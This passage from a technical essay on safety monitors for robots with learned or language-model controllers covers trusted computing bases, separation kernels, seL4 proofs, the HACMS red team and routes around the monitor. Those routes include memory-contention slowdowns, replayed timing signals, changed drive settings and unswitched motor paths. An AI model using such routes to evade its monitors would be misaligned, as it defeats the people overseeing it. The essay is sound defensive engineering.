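for delays up to a quarter of a second. Because of the square root, small delays do disproportionate harm. If the scheduler runs the monitor 10 milliseconds late, the robot hits the wall at 0.4 m/s. If the timer runs at half speed, the monitor takes a reading every 0.1 s instead of every 0.05 s, and the worst-case impact is at about 0.9 m/s.

An unrelated program can cause such a delay without touching the monitor's code. NC State University's *Dependable Systems* (2025), a set of lecture slides on embedded computers, lists many ways for one faulty program to stall the others. The faulty program can disable interrupts (the signals that make the processor switch to urgent work), loop forever at high priority, take a shared resource and never release it, fill the queues through which programs exchange data, use up the operating system's memory, or crash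 the operating system.

The table contains only parts that the stop uses directly. A part also belongs in the base if it can alter, delay or starve something that is already there. Engineers can apply this rule repeatedly. If B₀ is the set of parts in the table, then

Bₙ₊₁ = Bₙ ∪ { x : x can alter, delay or starve some part of Bₙ },

and the trusted computing base is the set they have when a further round adds nothing.

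On a shared operating system, the trusted computing base grows quickly. Most Linux drivers run inside the kernel with access to all of its memory, so every loaded driver is in the base, including the graphics driver, which the neural network needs but the monitor never uses. Any program with administrator rights is in the base too, as are the server that distributes updates and the account of each employee who can publish one. If the manufacturer gives a language-model agent an administrator account, applying the rule again adds the agent. The base then includes the controlled system it should protect people from, and the guarantee holds only if that system behaves well, an assumption the monitor was meant to make unnecessary.

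The length of the list also limits how much a proof can reduce the risk. Suppose each of the eight entries in the table independently has a 1% chance of failing in a way that defeats the stop at some point in the robot's life. The chance that at least one of them fails is 1 − 0.99⁸, or about 7.7%. A perfect proof of the code in the first row lowers this to about 6.8%. The numbers are invented, and real parts don't all fail equally often, but a team that spends its whole budget on the first row will see a similar pattern. A controller that searches for weaknesses needs only one weak part, so the average failure rate hardly matters against it.

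A design change can sometimes remove an entry from the trusted computing base. If the motor drive brakes by itself whenever commands stop arriving, a power failure in the monitor's computer stops the robot. This works only if the robot is safe when it stands still.

### Moving the monitor to its own chip

Early Simplex systems ran the monitor and the fallback as ordinary applications, so they depended on nearly all of this trusted computing base. In *The system-level simplex architecture for improved real-time embedded system safety*, Bak, Chivukula and colleagues (2009) moved both to a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a chip whose circuits an engineer can configure after manufacture. In this design, called System-Level Simplex, the complex controller stays on the main processor with its operating system. The fallback doesn't depend on that operating system, so it still runs if the operating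 system crashes.

Bak and colleagues applied the design to an inverted pendulum and a cardiac pacemaker. On the pendulum, they injected faults into the controller software and the operating system, and report that the design withstood them. The pendulum is a hard test in one respect, because it falls over if nothing controls it, so the fallback has to keep working after the main computer fails. For the pacemaker, they compared the design's guarantees with those of a previous-generation pacemaker instead of running the same test.

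Fault injection covers only the faults somebody thought of, which is the weakness Anderson saw in break-in tests. The layout of System-Level Simplex is a better argument for it, because the fallback doesn't run on the operating system, so no one has to list every way the operating system can crash.

Moving the monitor into hardware adds parts to the base as well as removing them. In his master's thesis, *Industrial Application of the System-Level Simplex Architecture for Real-Time Embedded System Safety*, Bak (2009) used model checking to help create and verify the decision logic. In model checking, a program explores every state that a model of the design can reach. Bak then generated the hardware description from the decision logic. Generating the description avoids errors in translating the design by hand, but now the generator has to be correct, and so do the tools that turn its output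 into a chip configuration. Anderson had the same concern about compilers in 1972, and wanted either the compilers certified free of hidden "trap doors" or their output checked independently.

For the braking robot, the trusted computing base can exclude the operating system, the main processor and the drivers for the wireless card and graphics processor. It still includes the monitor's chip, the chip's configuration, clock and power supply, and the stored braking rate. If the chip loads its configuration at startup from a file on the main computer, which is a common shortcut, whoever controls the main computer also controls the monitor. Under the rule for enlarging the base, all the excluded components must then be included again.

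Mohan and colleagues used this layout for S3A in 2012. Their chip reads the sensors itself and writes the values to two memories, one shared with the complex controller and one for the monitor and the fallback. If the complex controller overwrites the shared copy, it corrupts only its own input. The complex controller also sends its motor commands through shared memory, and the chip controls whether they reach the motors.

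The S3A prototype has one more trusted part, an Arduino Uno microcontroller board that connects an off-the-shelf pendulum to the chip. Mohan and colleagues discussed the board as a possible source of delay and observed no problem. But all sensor readings and motor commands pass through it, including the fallback's commands, so the board and its program belong to the trusted computing base.

### Timing the untrusted processor

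A monitor on a separate chip sees only the plant and the commands it receives, so it can't react to an intruder who has taken over the controller on the main processor but has not yet done anything dangerous. S3A's new idea was to have the chip also measure how long the control program takes to run. Industrial control code does almost the same work in every cycle, so its running time hardly varies, and extra instructions make it longer.

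The pendulum's control program ran 50 times a second and took between 4.8 and 5.4 microseconds each time. It sent the chip a message at the start and end of each run, adding about 0.05 microseconds per message. If the second message arrived less than 4.6 or more than 5.7 microseconds after the first, the chip switched to the fallback. The program that runs when the processor has nothing else to do sent messages too. Without them, an intruder could have run code between the control program's runs without triggering the switch.

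Mohan and colleagues report that the chip detects a deviation of 0.6 microseconds within 5.7 microseconds. Their "malicious code" was a loop of extra arithmetic, because only its running time mattered for this purpose. For comparison, they took control of the pendulum and applied full voltage in the direction that would topple it fastest. A monitor that watched only the pendulum's physical state detected this after five control cycles, or 100 milliseconds.

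The paper's table of results gives this last figure as 10,000 microseconds (10 milliseconds), but the figure in the text is almost certainly right. Five cycles at 50 per second last 100 milliseconds, and only that value fits the claim that the timing check is faster by more than four orders of magnitude (100 milliseconds is about 17,500 times 5.7 microseconds).

The 0.6 microseconds is optimistic, though, because it is roughly the spread of the program's own running times. The chip enforces a wider window of 1.1 microseconds because messages take varying amounts of time to reach the chip. A run that would have taken 4.8 microseconds could take 0.8 microseconds longer, about 2,000 processor clock cycles, and still finish inside the window.

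Most of the 100 milliseconds is presumably the time that full voltage needs to push the pendulum to the point where the monitor has to act, so the comparison doesn't mean that ordinary Simplex reacts 17,500 times too slowly. The timing check gives an early warning, but the guarantee still comes from monitoring the pendulum. Mohan and colleagues likewise say that the monitor still blocks dangerous commands if an intruder defeats every timing check.

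The timing check relies on messages from the processor under suspicion, so an intruder who controls that processor might be able to defeat the check by continuing to send them on schedule. Mohan and colleagues raise this problem for a related check, in which the processor reports how many instructions it has executed. An intruder could record genuine values and replay them. They propose a small change to the processor that lets the monitoring chip read the instruction counter directly.

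They also concede that Simplex protects only against harms that somebody specified in advance. Stuxnet damaged motors by running them alternately very fast and very slowly, and a monitor with no rule against this would have allowed every command. If the braking robot's monitor checks only the distance to the wall, it will let the learned controller swing an arm into a bystander. Shrinking the trusted computing base does not prevent these harms, because they can occur even when every part of it works as designed.

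Timing checks work poorly for learned controllers, which S3A did not have to handle. A network with fixed weights performs the same multiplications in every cycle, so its running time is steady. If someone replaced the weights with ones that make the system steer towards people, the running time would stay the same and a timing check would miss the change. A language-model agent's running time depends on how much text it generates, so a narrow timing window would not fit it.

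### The Toyota throttle dispute

A prominent argument over whether a safety function depended on the thing it guarded concerned Toyota cars with electronic throttles. In these cars, a computer opens the throttle when the driver presses the pedal, and software fail-safes are meant to limit the engine if something goes wrong. After many drivers reported that their cars had sped up by themselves, the US road-safety regulator, NHTSA, asked NASA engineers to investigate the electronics.

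When the U.S. Department of Transportation announced the results of NASA's Toyota investigation in 2011, NASA's principal engineer on the study said that it had found "no evidence that a malfunction in electronics caused large unintended accelerations". The known causes of dangerous cases were mechanical, with pedals either sticking or becoming trapped. The transportation secretary, Ray LaHood, declared that there was no electronic cause. IEEE Spectrum's *NASA Can't Find Unintended Acceleration Causes in Toyota's Electronic Throttle Control System* contrasted his statement with the engineers' more cautious one, that they could not find solid evidence of such a cause. NASA's technical report, *National Highway Traffic Safety Administration Toyota Unintended Acceleration Investigation*, covers the throttle's fail-safes and a range of postulated faults, and does not rule out software as a cause.

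*An Examination of the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration* (Kane, Liberman and colleagues, 2011) reviewed the two agencies' work from publicly available documents. The claim about a shared task came later, at a 2013 Oklahoma trial over a fatal crash of a 2005 Camry. An expert witness for the plaintiffs, who had studied the source code, testified that a single software task both computed the throttle opening and ran many of the fail-safes. He said that if a memory error stopped that task, the throttle could stay open and those fail-safes would stop at the same moment. Toyota's lawyers argued that the driver had pressed the wrong pedal. The jury found for the plaintiffs, and Toyota settled before the jury decided on punitive damages.

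NASA's finding and the witness's claim can both be true. NASA looked for evidence that electronics had caused the accelerations drivers reported. The witness described what one fault could do, and that fault might be possible even if it has never happened on a road. If he was right about the shared task, the throttle function was in the trusted computing base of its own fail-safes. That is a design defect regardless of what caused the crash in Oklahoma, but the defect alone is poor evidence of the cause.

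Robot software can have the same defect in a less obvious form. A monitor written as a function inside the controller's own loop passes every ordinary test but stops whenever the loop hangs. A monitor running as a separate task would survive that fault, but it would need a separate processor to survive an operating system crash.

### Whether a separate chip only moves the trust

One objection to S3A and System-Level Simplex is that they replace one trusted computer with another. The guarantee still depends on the chip being correct and on no one tampering with it.

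Mohan and colleagues reply that the chip only has to keep the plant safe, while the complex controller has to do useful work with it. Engineers who want better performance will therefore change the complex controller and leave the safety logic alone. The safety logic can then stay simple and fixed, with no way to reconfigure the chip while the system runs. A manufacturer could even build the logic into a chip with permanent circuits.

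Mohan and colleagues expect a product to use a trusted microcontroller, partly because FPGAs typically lack circuits for floating-point arithmetic. A microcontroller runs software, so the trusted computing base again includes firmware and perhaps a way to update it, though both would be much smaller than on the main computer.

The reply is convincing for a robot that only has to stop before a wall. Comparing a distance with a threshold takes a few lines of code, which stay the same when the manufacturer retrains the learned controller. The reply is less convincing for a robot that works next to people, because a monitor that has to tell a hand from a cardboard box in a camera image will probably need a neural network of its own. Nobody can analyse such a network completely, and the manufacturer will want to update it every time it misses a hand.

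## Separation kernels and hypervisors: isolating the monitor on a shared computer

A monitor that compares one distance with a threshold can run on its own small chip, as in System-Level Simplex, but one that processes lidar scans or camera images needs a faster processor. A small rover or drone may not have the space, battery power or weight allowance for a second fast processor. Many designers therefore run the monitor and the learned controller on the same computer and rely on software to isolate the monitor from the controller.

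That software is usually a separation kernel or a hypervisor. A separation kernel is a small kernel that makes partitions of one computer behave like separate machines connected only by declared channels. A hypervisor runs several operating systems on one computer and controls what each can access. A small hypervisor with fixed partitions can serve as a separation kernel.

The partitions need isolation in space, so that the controller cannot alter the monitor's memory or operate its devices, and isolation in time, so that the controller cannot make the monitor run late. Engineers understand isolation in space much better than isolation in time.

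### Rushby's separation kernel

John Rushby introduced the separation kernel because he thought existing security kernels had too much to do. They enforced one security policy over a whole computer, and programs for ordinary jobs such as printing didn't fit the policy. Designers exempted those programs, and then had to trust each of them as well as the kernel.

Rushby (1981), in *Design and Verification of Secure Systems*, starts from a set of separate machines, each with one job, joined by a few wires. It is easy to see which machine can influence which. The kernel only has to reproduce this arrangement on a single processor so closely that no program can detect the difference. For a robot, the arrangement would be two machines joined by only two wires. One wire carries sensor readings from the monitor's machine to the controller's, and the other carries proposed motor commands back.

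Someone then has to prove that information flows between the partitions only through the declared channels. This is awkward to prove directly because some flow is allowed, so Rushby cuts the declared channels for the purposes of the proof. In software, a channel is a shared object X that one partition writes and another reads. To cut it, he replaces X with two separate copies, X₁ for the writer and X₂ for the reader. If the two partitions can then be proved completely isolated, X was the only channel between them.

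To define complete isolation, let s be the state of the whole computer, M(s) the part of it that the monitor's partition can observe, and C(s) the part that the controller's partition can observe. Suppose the controller executes one instruction, which takes the computer from s to s′. Isolation requires

M(s′) = M(s)

C(s′) = f(C(s)),

where f is the effect the instruction would have on a machine that the controller had to itself. By the first equation, nothing changes for the monitor. By the second, nothing of the monitor's affects the result. Rushby adds four more conditions, which cover devices and the choice of the next instruction.

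The first equation rules out the earlier example, in which the controller altered the braking rate in the monitor's memory, because that would change M(s). But neither equation includes time. Rushby's example was a working kernel called the Secure User Environment, which ran on a PDP-11/34 minicomputer and let each program keep the processor until the program gave it up. Rushby treated denial of service as a reliability issue, not a security problem, because the whole machine served a single function. On that kernel, a learned controller stuck in a loop would keep the monitor from ever running again and still satisfy both equations.

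The kernel also doesn't check what passes through a channel. Rushby and Randell (1983) treat separation and mediation (controlling the communication between separated parts) as distinct concerns that need distinct mechanisms. On a robot, the kernel handles separation and leaves mediation to the monitor and the switch. The program that reads the controller's messages is therefore part of the trusted computing base and must handle any sequence of bits it receives.

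### Memory, devices and direct memory access

A kernel enforces isolation in space mainly through the memory management unit (MMU), a part of the processor that checks every memory address a program uses against a table. Only the kernel can change the table. If the controller's table has no entry for the monitor's memory, no instruction the controller runs can reach that memory. In Rushby's example, each partition had a fixed region of memory, which helped keep the kernel to about 5,000 words of memory.

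The same tables can protect devices. Programs operate many devices by writing to registers that have memory addresses, so the kernel can put the motor drive's registers in the monitor's table and leave them out of the controller's. This also helps with condition 3, provided the designer accounts for every route to the motors, including the maintenance port in the earlier example.

The MMU does not control direct memory access (DMA), in which a device such as a network card or graphics processor reads and writes memory by itself. If the controller can program such a device, it can use the device to overwrite the monitor's code. Rushby's example excluded DMA altogether. NICTA (2013), the Australian research centre that developed the seL4 kernel, proved that the kernel keeps information from leaking between partitions, but the proof applied only with DMA disabled and without interrupts from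 devices.

A robot maker can't easily give up DMA, because the graphics processors and accelerators that run large neural networks depend on it. Many modern chips have an IOMMU (Arm calls it an SMMU), which checks the memory addresses that devices use. If configured correctly, the IOMMU restricts the controller's graphics processor to the controller's memory. The IOMMU and the code that configures it then become part of the trusted computing base.

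### What the seL4 proofs establish

seL4 has the strongest published evidence of any kernel of this kind. The seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Proofs* describes a stack of machine-checked proofs, three of which matter most here:

- Functional correctness means that the kernel's C code does exactly what its specification describes and nothing else.
- Integrity means that a program on top of the kernel cannot modify data without authorisation.
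- Confidentiality means that a program cannot learn another program's information without authorisation.

A functionally correct kernel does not necessarily isolate the monitor. If the configuration lets the learned controller write to the monitor's memory, a correct kernel will carry out the write. The integrity proof rules out such writes, but only for configurations that meet its conditions, such as giving isolated programs no write access to each other.

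Confidentiality matters even for a robot's brakes, because a controller that can read the monitor's code and thresholds can find its weak points without trial and error. The agents in the Hugging Face incident put a lot of effort into learning how their scorer worked.

The Foundation reports that nobody has found a functional correctness defect in the roughly 10,000 lines of verified code in more than 15 years of use. Over the same period, people found defects in unverified parts of the kernel, including its support for multicore processors and for virtual machines on Intel chips. The Foundation promotes seL4 and is not neutral, but we would expect this contrast if the proofs work.

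The proofs still depend on assumptions, which the seL4 Foundation lists in *What the Proofs Assume*. The hardware must work as the formal model predicts and be free of tampering. The proofs also assume that about 340 lines of Arm assembly code and about 1,200 lines of boot code are correct. Any device that uses DMA must be well behaved, which in practice means that someone has to verify its driver. The confidentiality proof doesn't cover timing channels, through which one program can learn about another by measuring how long operations take.

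A robot maker also has to check which proofs exist for a particular chip. The seL4 Foundation's *Verified Configurations* gave this picture in May 2026:

| Processor type (example board) | Runs virtual machines in hardware? | Finished proofs |
|---|---|---|
| 32-bit Arm (Sabre Lite) | No | Functional correctness, integrity, confidentiality |
| 32-bit Arm (Tegra TK1) | Yes | Functional correctness |
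| 64-bit Arm (Jetson TX2) | Yes | Functional correctness; integrity in progress |
| 64-bit RISC-V (HiFive) | No | Functional correctness, integrity, confidentiality |
| 64-bit Intel-type | No | Functional correctness |

None of these configurations includes the IOMMU or SMMU. In 2024 the seL4 Foundation said that its proofs covered a single core and that it planned a verified multicore design. Collins Aerospace (2025) ran autonomy software in a virtual machine on seL4, but had to move two of the applications to a simulator because they didn't fit on a single core.

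A typical robot with a learned controller would run Linux in a virtual machine, use several cores and give a graphics processor access to memory. No seL4 configuration has a complete proof that covers all three together. The monitor on such a robot may well be properly isolated, but the robot's maker would have to show this partly by testing and review, as with any other kernel.

### A red team inside the helicopter

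The best-known test of this kind of isolation on real vehicles is HACMS, a programme of DARPA, the US military's research agency. It used a small quadcopter and Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a full-sized helicopter that can fly with or without a pilot. A red team of professional hackers attacked both vehicles before and after a redesign.

The red team won easily at first. Aviation Today's *Rockwell Collins-Led Team Demos Ability to Guard Flight Control Software From Attack* (2017) describes how the team got from the quadcopter's camera software to the encryption keys through a flaw in the memory protection between them. The team then replaced the ground station with its own and took over the aircraft. On the helicopter, it reached the flight-control computer.

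*A Formal Approach to Constructing Secure Air Vehicle Software* (Cofer, Gacek and colleagues, 2018) describes the redesign. Each vehicle had a flight-control computer, which flew the aircraft, and a mission computer, which communicated with the ground and hosted payloads such as the camera. seL4 kept the mission computer's functions in separate partitions. A tool generated the partitions and their channels from a model of the whole system, so programs could communicate only if the model connected them. The developers also rewrote the quadcopter's flight-control software in a language that prevents common memory errors.

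According to DARPA's *HACMS*, the red team then had six weeks to break into the redesigned helicopter and failed. DARPA next gave the team access to the camera's partition, as if it had already broken in. The team still could not get out of the partition or disrupt anything outside it. The developers repeated the test in flight with two pilots on board. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Cyber-defense software in the real world* (2019) adds that the attacks in flight came from rogue camera software and from an infected USB stick inserted during maintenance.

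Anderson's objection to break-in tests applies here too, since a failed attack doesn't prove that the system is secure. But this test was hard for a break-in test, because the red team had the source code, the design documents and the results of the developers' own analysis.

DARPA overstates the protection when it writes that the hackers were "mathematically guaranteed" to remain in the camera partition. The quadcopter's camera software ran in a Linux virtual machine, and even in 2026 no seL4 configuration with hardware virtualization has a finished integrity proof. Cofer and colleagues also acknowledge that most of the tool that generated the system was not formally verified.

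HACMS also did not address two problems that matter for a monitor. The flight controller had its own computer, so the experiment never put an attacker on the same processor, where it could have slowed the controller down. On the helicopter, the flight computer also ran an unverified commercial operating system, which the developers accepted because the mission computer separated it from the outside world.

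The other omission is protection against harmful commands that are permitted. Cofer and colleagues assume that an authorised user may issue any command, including one that destroys the aircraft. That is reasonable for a military operator, but on a robot with runtime assurance, the learned controller is an authorised source of motor commands. Isolation prevents it from sending commands by other routes, but a monitor is needed to stop it from using the permitted route to drive the robot into a wall.

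### Delay through shared hardware

Two programs on different cores of one chip usually share main memory and the connections to it, and often a cache (a small, fast store for recently used data). If one program uses these heavily, the other has to wait, even though neither can read or write the other's memory. Interrupts can also cause delay, because the kernel has to handle each one before returning to what it was doing.

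Chen, Feng and colleagues demonstrated the effect on a flying quadcopter in *A Container-based DoS Attack-Resilient Control Framework for Real-Time UAV Systems* (2018). Its Raspberry Pi computer ran the untrusted software in a container, a lighter form of isolation in which all programs share one Linux kernel. The container had one of the four cores to itself, and the trusted controller ran outside it with a higher priority. When Chen and colleagues started a program in the container mid-flight that only read or wrote a large array, the drone drifted and soon crashed.

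No other program was running in the container, so the trusted fallback controller must have been flying the drone. The controller's code was intact and it had cores that the container couldn't use, but it failed because its memory access became too slow.

Chen and colleagues published flight paths but not execution times. *Denial-of-Service Attacks on Shared Cache in Multicore* (Bechtel and Yun, 2019) reports execution times measured on a common embedded chip. A victim program on its own core ran more than 300 times slower when carefully written programs ran on the other cores.

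If the braking robot's monitor normally takes one millisecond per check, a 300-fold slowdown would stretch that to 0.3 s. Even with no other delay, the robot would cover 0.6 m before braking and need another 0.5 m to stop. That is 1.1 m in total, but the monitor switches 0.7 m from the wall, so the robot would hit the wall at about 1.8 m/s.

That is close to a worst case, because Bechtel and Yun designed their programs to cause as much delay as possible and their victim program depended on the shared cache. A monitor that only compares two numbers can keep its data in its core's private cache, so it would probably be delayed much less. A monitor that processes lidar scans would be more exposed, and is also the kind most likely to share a chip with the controller.

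One countermeasure, cache partitioning, reserves part of the shared cache for each program. This stops the controller from pushing the monitor's data out of the cache, but it didn't prevent the slowdown that Bechtel and Yun measured. The programs still shared a small buffer inside the cache that holds data on its way back to main memory, and they traced the slowdown to that buffer.

Bandwidth reservation limits how fast each core may use memory. Chen and colleagues repeated their experiment with MemGuard, an addition to Linux that counts each core's memory accesses and blocks the core when it has used up its budget for the current period. The drone wobbled briefly and then stabilised.

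A shorter budget period reduces the time the monitor might have to wait for memory. Suppose the memory can deliver 1,000 megabytes a second and the controller's budget is 0.7 megabytes per millisecond. The controller could use its whole budget at the start of each millisecond and occupy the memory for 0.7 ms. If the monitor had to wait that long, the robot would travel 1.4 mm, which a small buffer covers. With a period of 100 ms and a proportional budget, the wait could be 70 ms, or 14 cm of travel. A strict budget also slows the neural network whenever it needs more memory bandwidth than its share.

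In the US advisory circular AC 20-193 and its European counterpart, AMC 20-193, aviation regulators ask applicants for certification to identify the "interference channels" through which software on one core could affect software on another, and to verify that their countermeasures work. This approach suits aircraft software, which changes rarely and behaves similarly on every flight. But a retrained network or a language-model agent that writes new programs may use memory in ways that no test covered. For such software, it is better to rely on an enforced budget than on measurements of past behaviour.

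### Trusted execution environments

Many processors include a trusted execution environment, a protected area where sensitive code can run even if the main operating system is compromised. On Arm chips, a hardware feature called TrustZone divides the system into a "secure world" and a "normal world", and programs in the normal world can't read or write the secure world's memory.

These environments are less suitable for a monitor than they first appear. Manufacturers introduced them mainly to protect things like payment keys on phones, where the normal operating system typically decides when the secure code runs. If a compromised operating system never calls the secure code, the keys stay secret and the owner just can't pay. But if it never calls the monitor, the learned controller stays in charge. The monitor's memory is still intact, so condition 1 holds, but condition 2 fails.

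Jinwen Wang and colleagues (2022) designed *RT-TEE*, a trusted execution environment for robots and vehicles. It uses hardware timers and interrupts to ensure that secure code gets the processor on time, regardless of what the normal operating system does. A scheduler in the secure world decides which tasks run. A checking layer controls access to sensors and motors, because timely execution would be useless if the normal world could block the monitor's access to the brakes. The team tested the design in simulation and on a real quadcopter.

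The secure world needs device drivers to operate sensors and motors, but drivers are large and often faulty, so adding them weakens its security. Wang and colleagues stripped the drivers down and confined them within the secure world. A monitor in such an environment still shares memory and caches with the controller, so it needs protection from slowdowns as well as a guaranteed turn on the processor.

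### A pendulum and a rover under CLARE

*The use of the Simplex architecture to enhance safety* (Nesti, Salamini and colleagues, 2026) presents a design that combines the parts described so far. A learned controller and its monitor share one chip under CLARE, a commercial hypervisor that runs directly on the hardware. A "rich" domain runs Linux and the neural network, while a "safe" domain contains the monitor, the fallback and the switch. CLARE partitions the cache between the two domains and reserves memory bandwidth.

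The first machine was a rotating inverted pendulum. The safe domain ran a small real-time operating system on one of the four main cores, and the rich domain ran Linux on the other three. Linux had no access to the sensors or the motor. The safe domain measured the pendulum's state and sent it to the network through one channel, and the network returned a motor command through another.

The monitor made two checks every 2 ms. It confirmed that a fresh command had arrived, so a stalled Linux system would trigger the fallback. It also calculated an "instability index".

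q(x) = xᵀPx,

where x contains the two angles of the pendulum and their speeds, and P is a fixed 4 × 4 matrix. The states with q(x) < 1 form an ellipsoid that lies, by design, inside the set from which the fallback can recover. When q reached 1, the fallback took over. The network got control back only when q had fallen below 0.1, which prevented rapid switching back and forth. In one recorded run, a strong push made the network lose control of the pendulum. The monitor switched, the fallback steadied the pendulum, and the network resumed.

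Nesti and colleagues measured the round trip from sending the state to receiving the network's command. Over 10,000 samples, it took between 289 and 3,976 microseconds, so the slowest finished only 24 microseconds before the end of the 4,000-microsecond control period. Calculating the index never took more than 0.4 microseconds. A late command only causes the monitor to switch to the fallback, but a slightly larger network could trigger this often enough to become a nuisance.

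The monitor does not meet the full Simplex condition from the first section because it checks only the pendulum's present state, while the proof requires a check on where the next command could take it. Nesti and colleagues acknowledge this. They left out the prediction because computing time was limited and the ellipsoid was much smaller than the true recoverable set, and the omission never caused a failure in their tests.

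The second machine was a four-wheeled rover that drove along a corridor about 20 m long. Each domain had two cores. The safe domain owned the lidar and the connection to the motors, while the rich domain owned the camera and the internet connection. They communicated through two buffers in shared memory, each writable by only one domain. In 10,000 trials with a small message, more than 99% of round trips took 10 microseconds or less. The lidar was much slower, producing a new scan every 100 ms.

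The monitor defined three zones around the rover. It limited the speed to 1.5 m/s in the outermost zone and 1 m/s in the middle one. In the innermost zone it stopped the rover, and a person had to confirm before the network could drive again. The rover stopped short of a wall after approaching at its top speed of about 3 m/s. When someone threw a cardboard box in front of it, the monitor triggered a stop within one 100 ms scan period.

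Nesti and colleagues also simulated an attack over the internet connection by doubling the network's speed commands. The rover wove from side to side and entered the outer zones, where the monitor limited its speed, and it finished the course without a collision. This tested the zones but not the hypervisor's isolation, although they present it as a demonstration of both. The doubled commands arrived through the declared channel, and the simulation included no attempt to bypass the hypervisor or slow down the safe domain. They concede that it "might not be a proper cyber-attack".

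The side zones have a more serious weakness. The corridor was only about 2 m wide, so Nesti and colleagues made these zones smaller to avoid constant false stops. They justify this partly by the network's 1 m/s output limit. But that limit is in the rich domain, which the design treats as untrusted, and the simulated attack removed it. One successful run at 2 m/s doesn't show that the smaller zones are large enough for that speed. The safe domain should enforce the 1 m/s limit.

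The rover's trusted computing base is also much larger than the pendulum's. Its safe domain runs a reduced version of Ubuntu Linux, the robot software framework ROS 2 and the vendors' software for the lidar and motor interface. A fault in any of these could stop the monitor. Nesti and colleagues chose ROS 2 because it came with working drivers, but they report that it sometimes behaved unexpectedly, and they suspect its complicated code is the cause.

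Both networks learned in simulators, and the described training does not include the monitor, so it gave neither an incentive to avoid takeovers. Nesti and colleagues say their design would also allow training on the physical machine. That would change the incentives, because they trained the pendulum's network with an evolution strategy, the type of algorithm that learned to disable its off switch in Langlois and Everitt's grid-world.

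Three of the paper's seven authors have shares in Accelerat, the company that sells CLARE. The paper gives no proof of the hypervisor and leaves the details of its security features out of scope. It makes a good case that a monitor and a neural network can share a chip and still meet their deadlines in ordinary operation. To show that the safe domain also meets its deadlines under attack, someone would have to repeat the pendulum experiment while a program on the Linux side uses as much memory as it can, as Chen and colleagues did on their drone. The pendulum's main cores are the same type as the Raspberry Pi's in the drone experiment.

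### How far to rely on software isolation

For a fixed network that only produces motor commands, a small hypervisor with fixed partitions protects the monitor's memory well. The maker's effort is then best spent on timing, because a runaway logging program can load the memory as heavily as a malicious program can.

A language-model agent that can run code is a different case, because it can try inputs until something breaks. Reports in 2026 that AI models had found flaws in hypervisors make this more than a theoretical concern. Large commercial hypervisors are the most exposed because they contain a lot of code, and some include an entire operating-system kernel. A robot in service for ten years will also accumulate known flaws unless somebody updates it, and the update path is part of the trusted computing base.

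With a verified kernel, such an agent has fewer places to look for flaws. It would have to find them in the parts that the proofs assume to be correct, such as boot code, device drivers, DMA settings and hardware. This advantage lasts only as long as the robot runs the verified configuration. A manufacturer that adds cores or a graphics processor to run a bigger network may lose the proof's guarantee without noticing, because the robot will still pass all its ordinary tests.

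Designers can also reduce what an agent could do from inside its partition. If the robot has an agent that plans errands and a network that steers, each can run in its own partition, with a channel between them that carries only destinations. An agent that broke out of its own programs would still have no access to the steering network's memory or the motor-command channel. The extra partition uses some memory and processor time, and the program that reads the destinations has to reject anything that is not a valid place on the map.

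## The switch: leaving no other path to the motors

A separation kernel confines the learned controller to its declared channels, but only on the computer that runs the kernel. The motors usually share a bus or a network with other devices, and a command from one of those devices bypasses both the kernel and the switch. Condition 3 therefore applies to the whole robot, including its cables, motor drives and service sockets. Security engineers call Anderson's "always invoked" requirement complete mediation, and for a robot it means every route from the controlled system to an actuator must pass through the switch.

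### Finding a bypass on the wiring diagram

An engineer can look for bypasses by drawing each component as a point, with an arrow from x to y wherever x can send commands to y, change y's settings or replace y's software. The engineer then erases the switch. If a chain of arrows still leads from the controlled system to a motor, the robot has a bypass.

The arrows for settings matter as much as the arrows for commands. A motor drive is a small computer that turns a requested speed into a current, and it has limits of its own. Suppose the drive does the braking in the earlier example, and the controlled system can lower the drive's maximum deceleration from 4 to 3 m/s². The monitor switches on time and the fallback's stop command arrives through the switch, but the robot brakes too gently and hits the wall at

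√(2² − 2 × 3 × 0.5) = 1 m/s.

Permission also has to be recent. *From Intent to Execution Grant* (2026), a proposal for controlling high-risk actions by AI systems, notes that complete mediation means reconsidering authorisation at every relevant access, because the facts behind a decision can change. If a switch approves a two-second motion only at the start, a robot moving at 2 m/s will travel 4 m on that approval, even if a person steps in front of it after the first half metre.

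The same paper treats exclusive control of the actuator and the absence of other paths as assumptions about the deployment. A proof of the monitor's code can't establish either, because both depend on cables, keys and permissions.

### Five routes and how to close them

| Route | How a command avoids the switch | How to close it |
|---|---|---|
| Motor bus | The learned controller's computer shares a bus with the drives and addresses them directly | Connect only the switch to the drives, or make the drives reject unauthenticated commands |
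| Drive settings and firmware | The controlled system changes a limit or loads new software into the drive | Lock the settings with a physical key; accept only firmware that the manufacturer has signed |
| Maintenance port | A cable left in place after a repair joins the port to the main computer | Remove the cable, and cut motor power whenever something occupies the port |
| Second computer | A docking program can drive the wheels, and it accepts requests from the learned controller | Send the docking program's commands through the switch too |
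| Remote commands | The controlled system asks a fleet server to move the robot | End the remote link at the input of the switch |

Wiring is the best of these methods because it leaves no key to steal or setting to change. If the drives still have to report speeds and temperatures to the learned controller, a one-way link can carry the reports. An optical fibre with only a transmitter at the drives' end and only a receiver at the controller's end cannot carry a command back.

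Where devices have to share a bus, the switch can attach to each command a code computed from the command, a counter and a secret key. The drive checks the code, and the counter lets it reject replayed messages. Identifying the sender this way is useful only if the controlled system can neither read the key nor cause a device that holds it to send commands on its behalf. The check also has to be fast. *From bits to atoms* (2026), a survey of safety in robots that use AI, recommends lightweight authentication because delay in a control loop can itself be dangerous.

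Factories already lock some parameters for reasons unrelated to attackers. *Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells* (2026) explains that engineers fix the protective field around a robot when they commission it, because they have to validate every configuration in acceptance tests. The paper's method therefore chooses among a few admissible configurations instead of adjusting the field continuously. A mobile robot could similarly store its validated settings in the monitor. But the monitor would have to use its own sensor readings to choose among them, because a field that is large enough in a narrow corridor may be too small in an open hall.

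For drives without such protections, a designer can put a checker in front of them. In *Protecting Actuators in Safety-Critical IoT Systems from Control Spoofing Attacks* (2019), the checker runs in a trusted execution environment and the ordinary control programs cannot reach the actuators. *You Can't Always Check What You Wanted* (2023) shows that checking every command can take too long. Its control program ran every 200 ms and issued four motor commands each time. Checking all four made the program take 261 ms and miss its deadline, so the design checks a random subset, such as two of the four.

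Random checks are a reasonable way to catch an intruder who keeps sending bad commands, but they do not satisfy condition 3. If half the commands are checked at random, a harmful command has an even chance of going through, and a robot moving at 2 m/s covers 0.4 m before the next cycle. A designer whose check is too slow to run on every command should simplify it, even if the simpler check stops the robot more often.

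### Safety limits in the computer they limit

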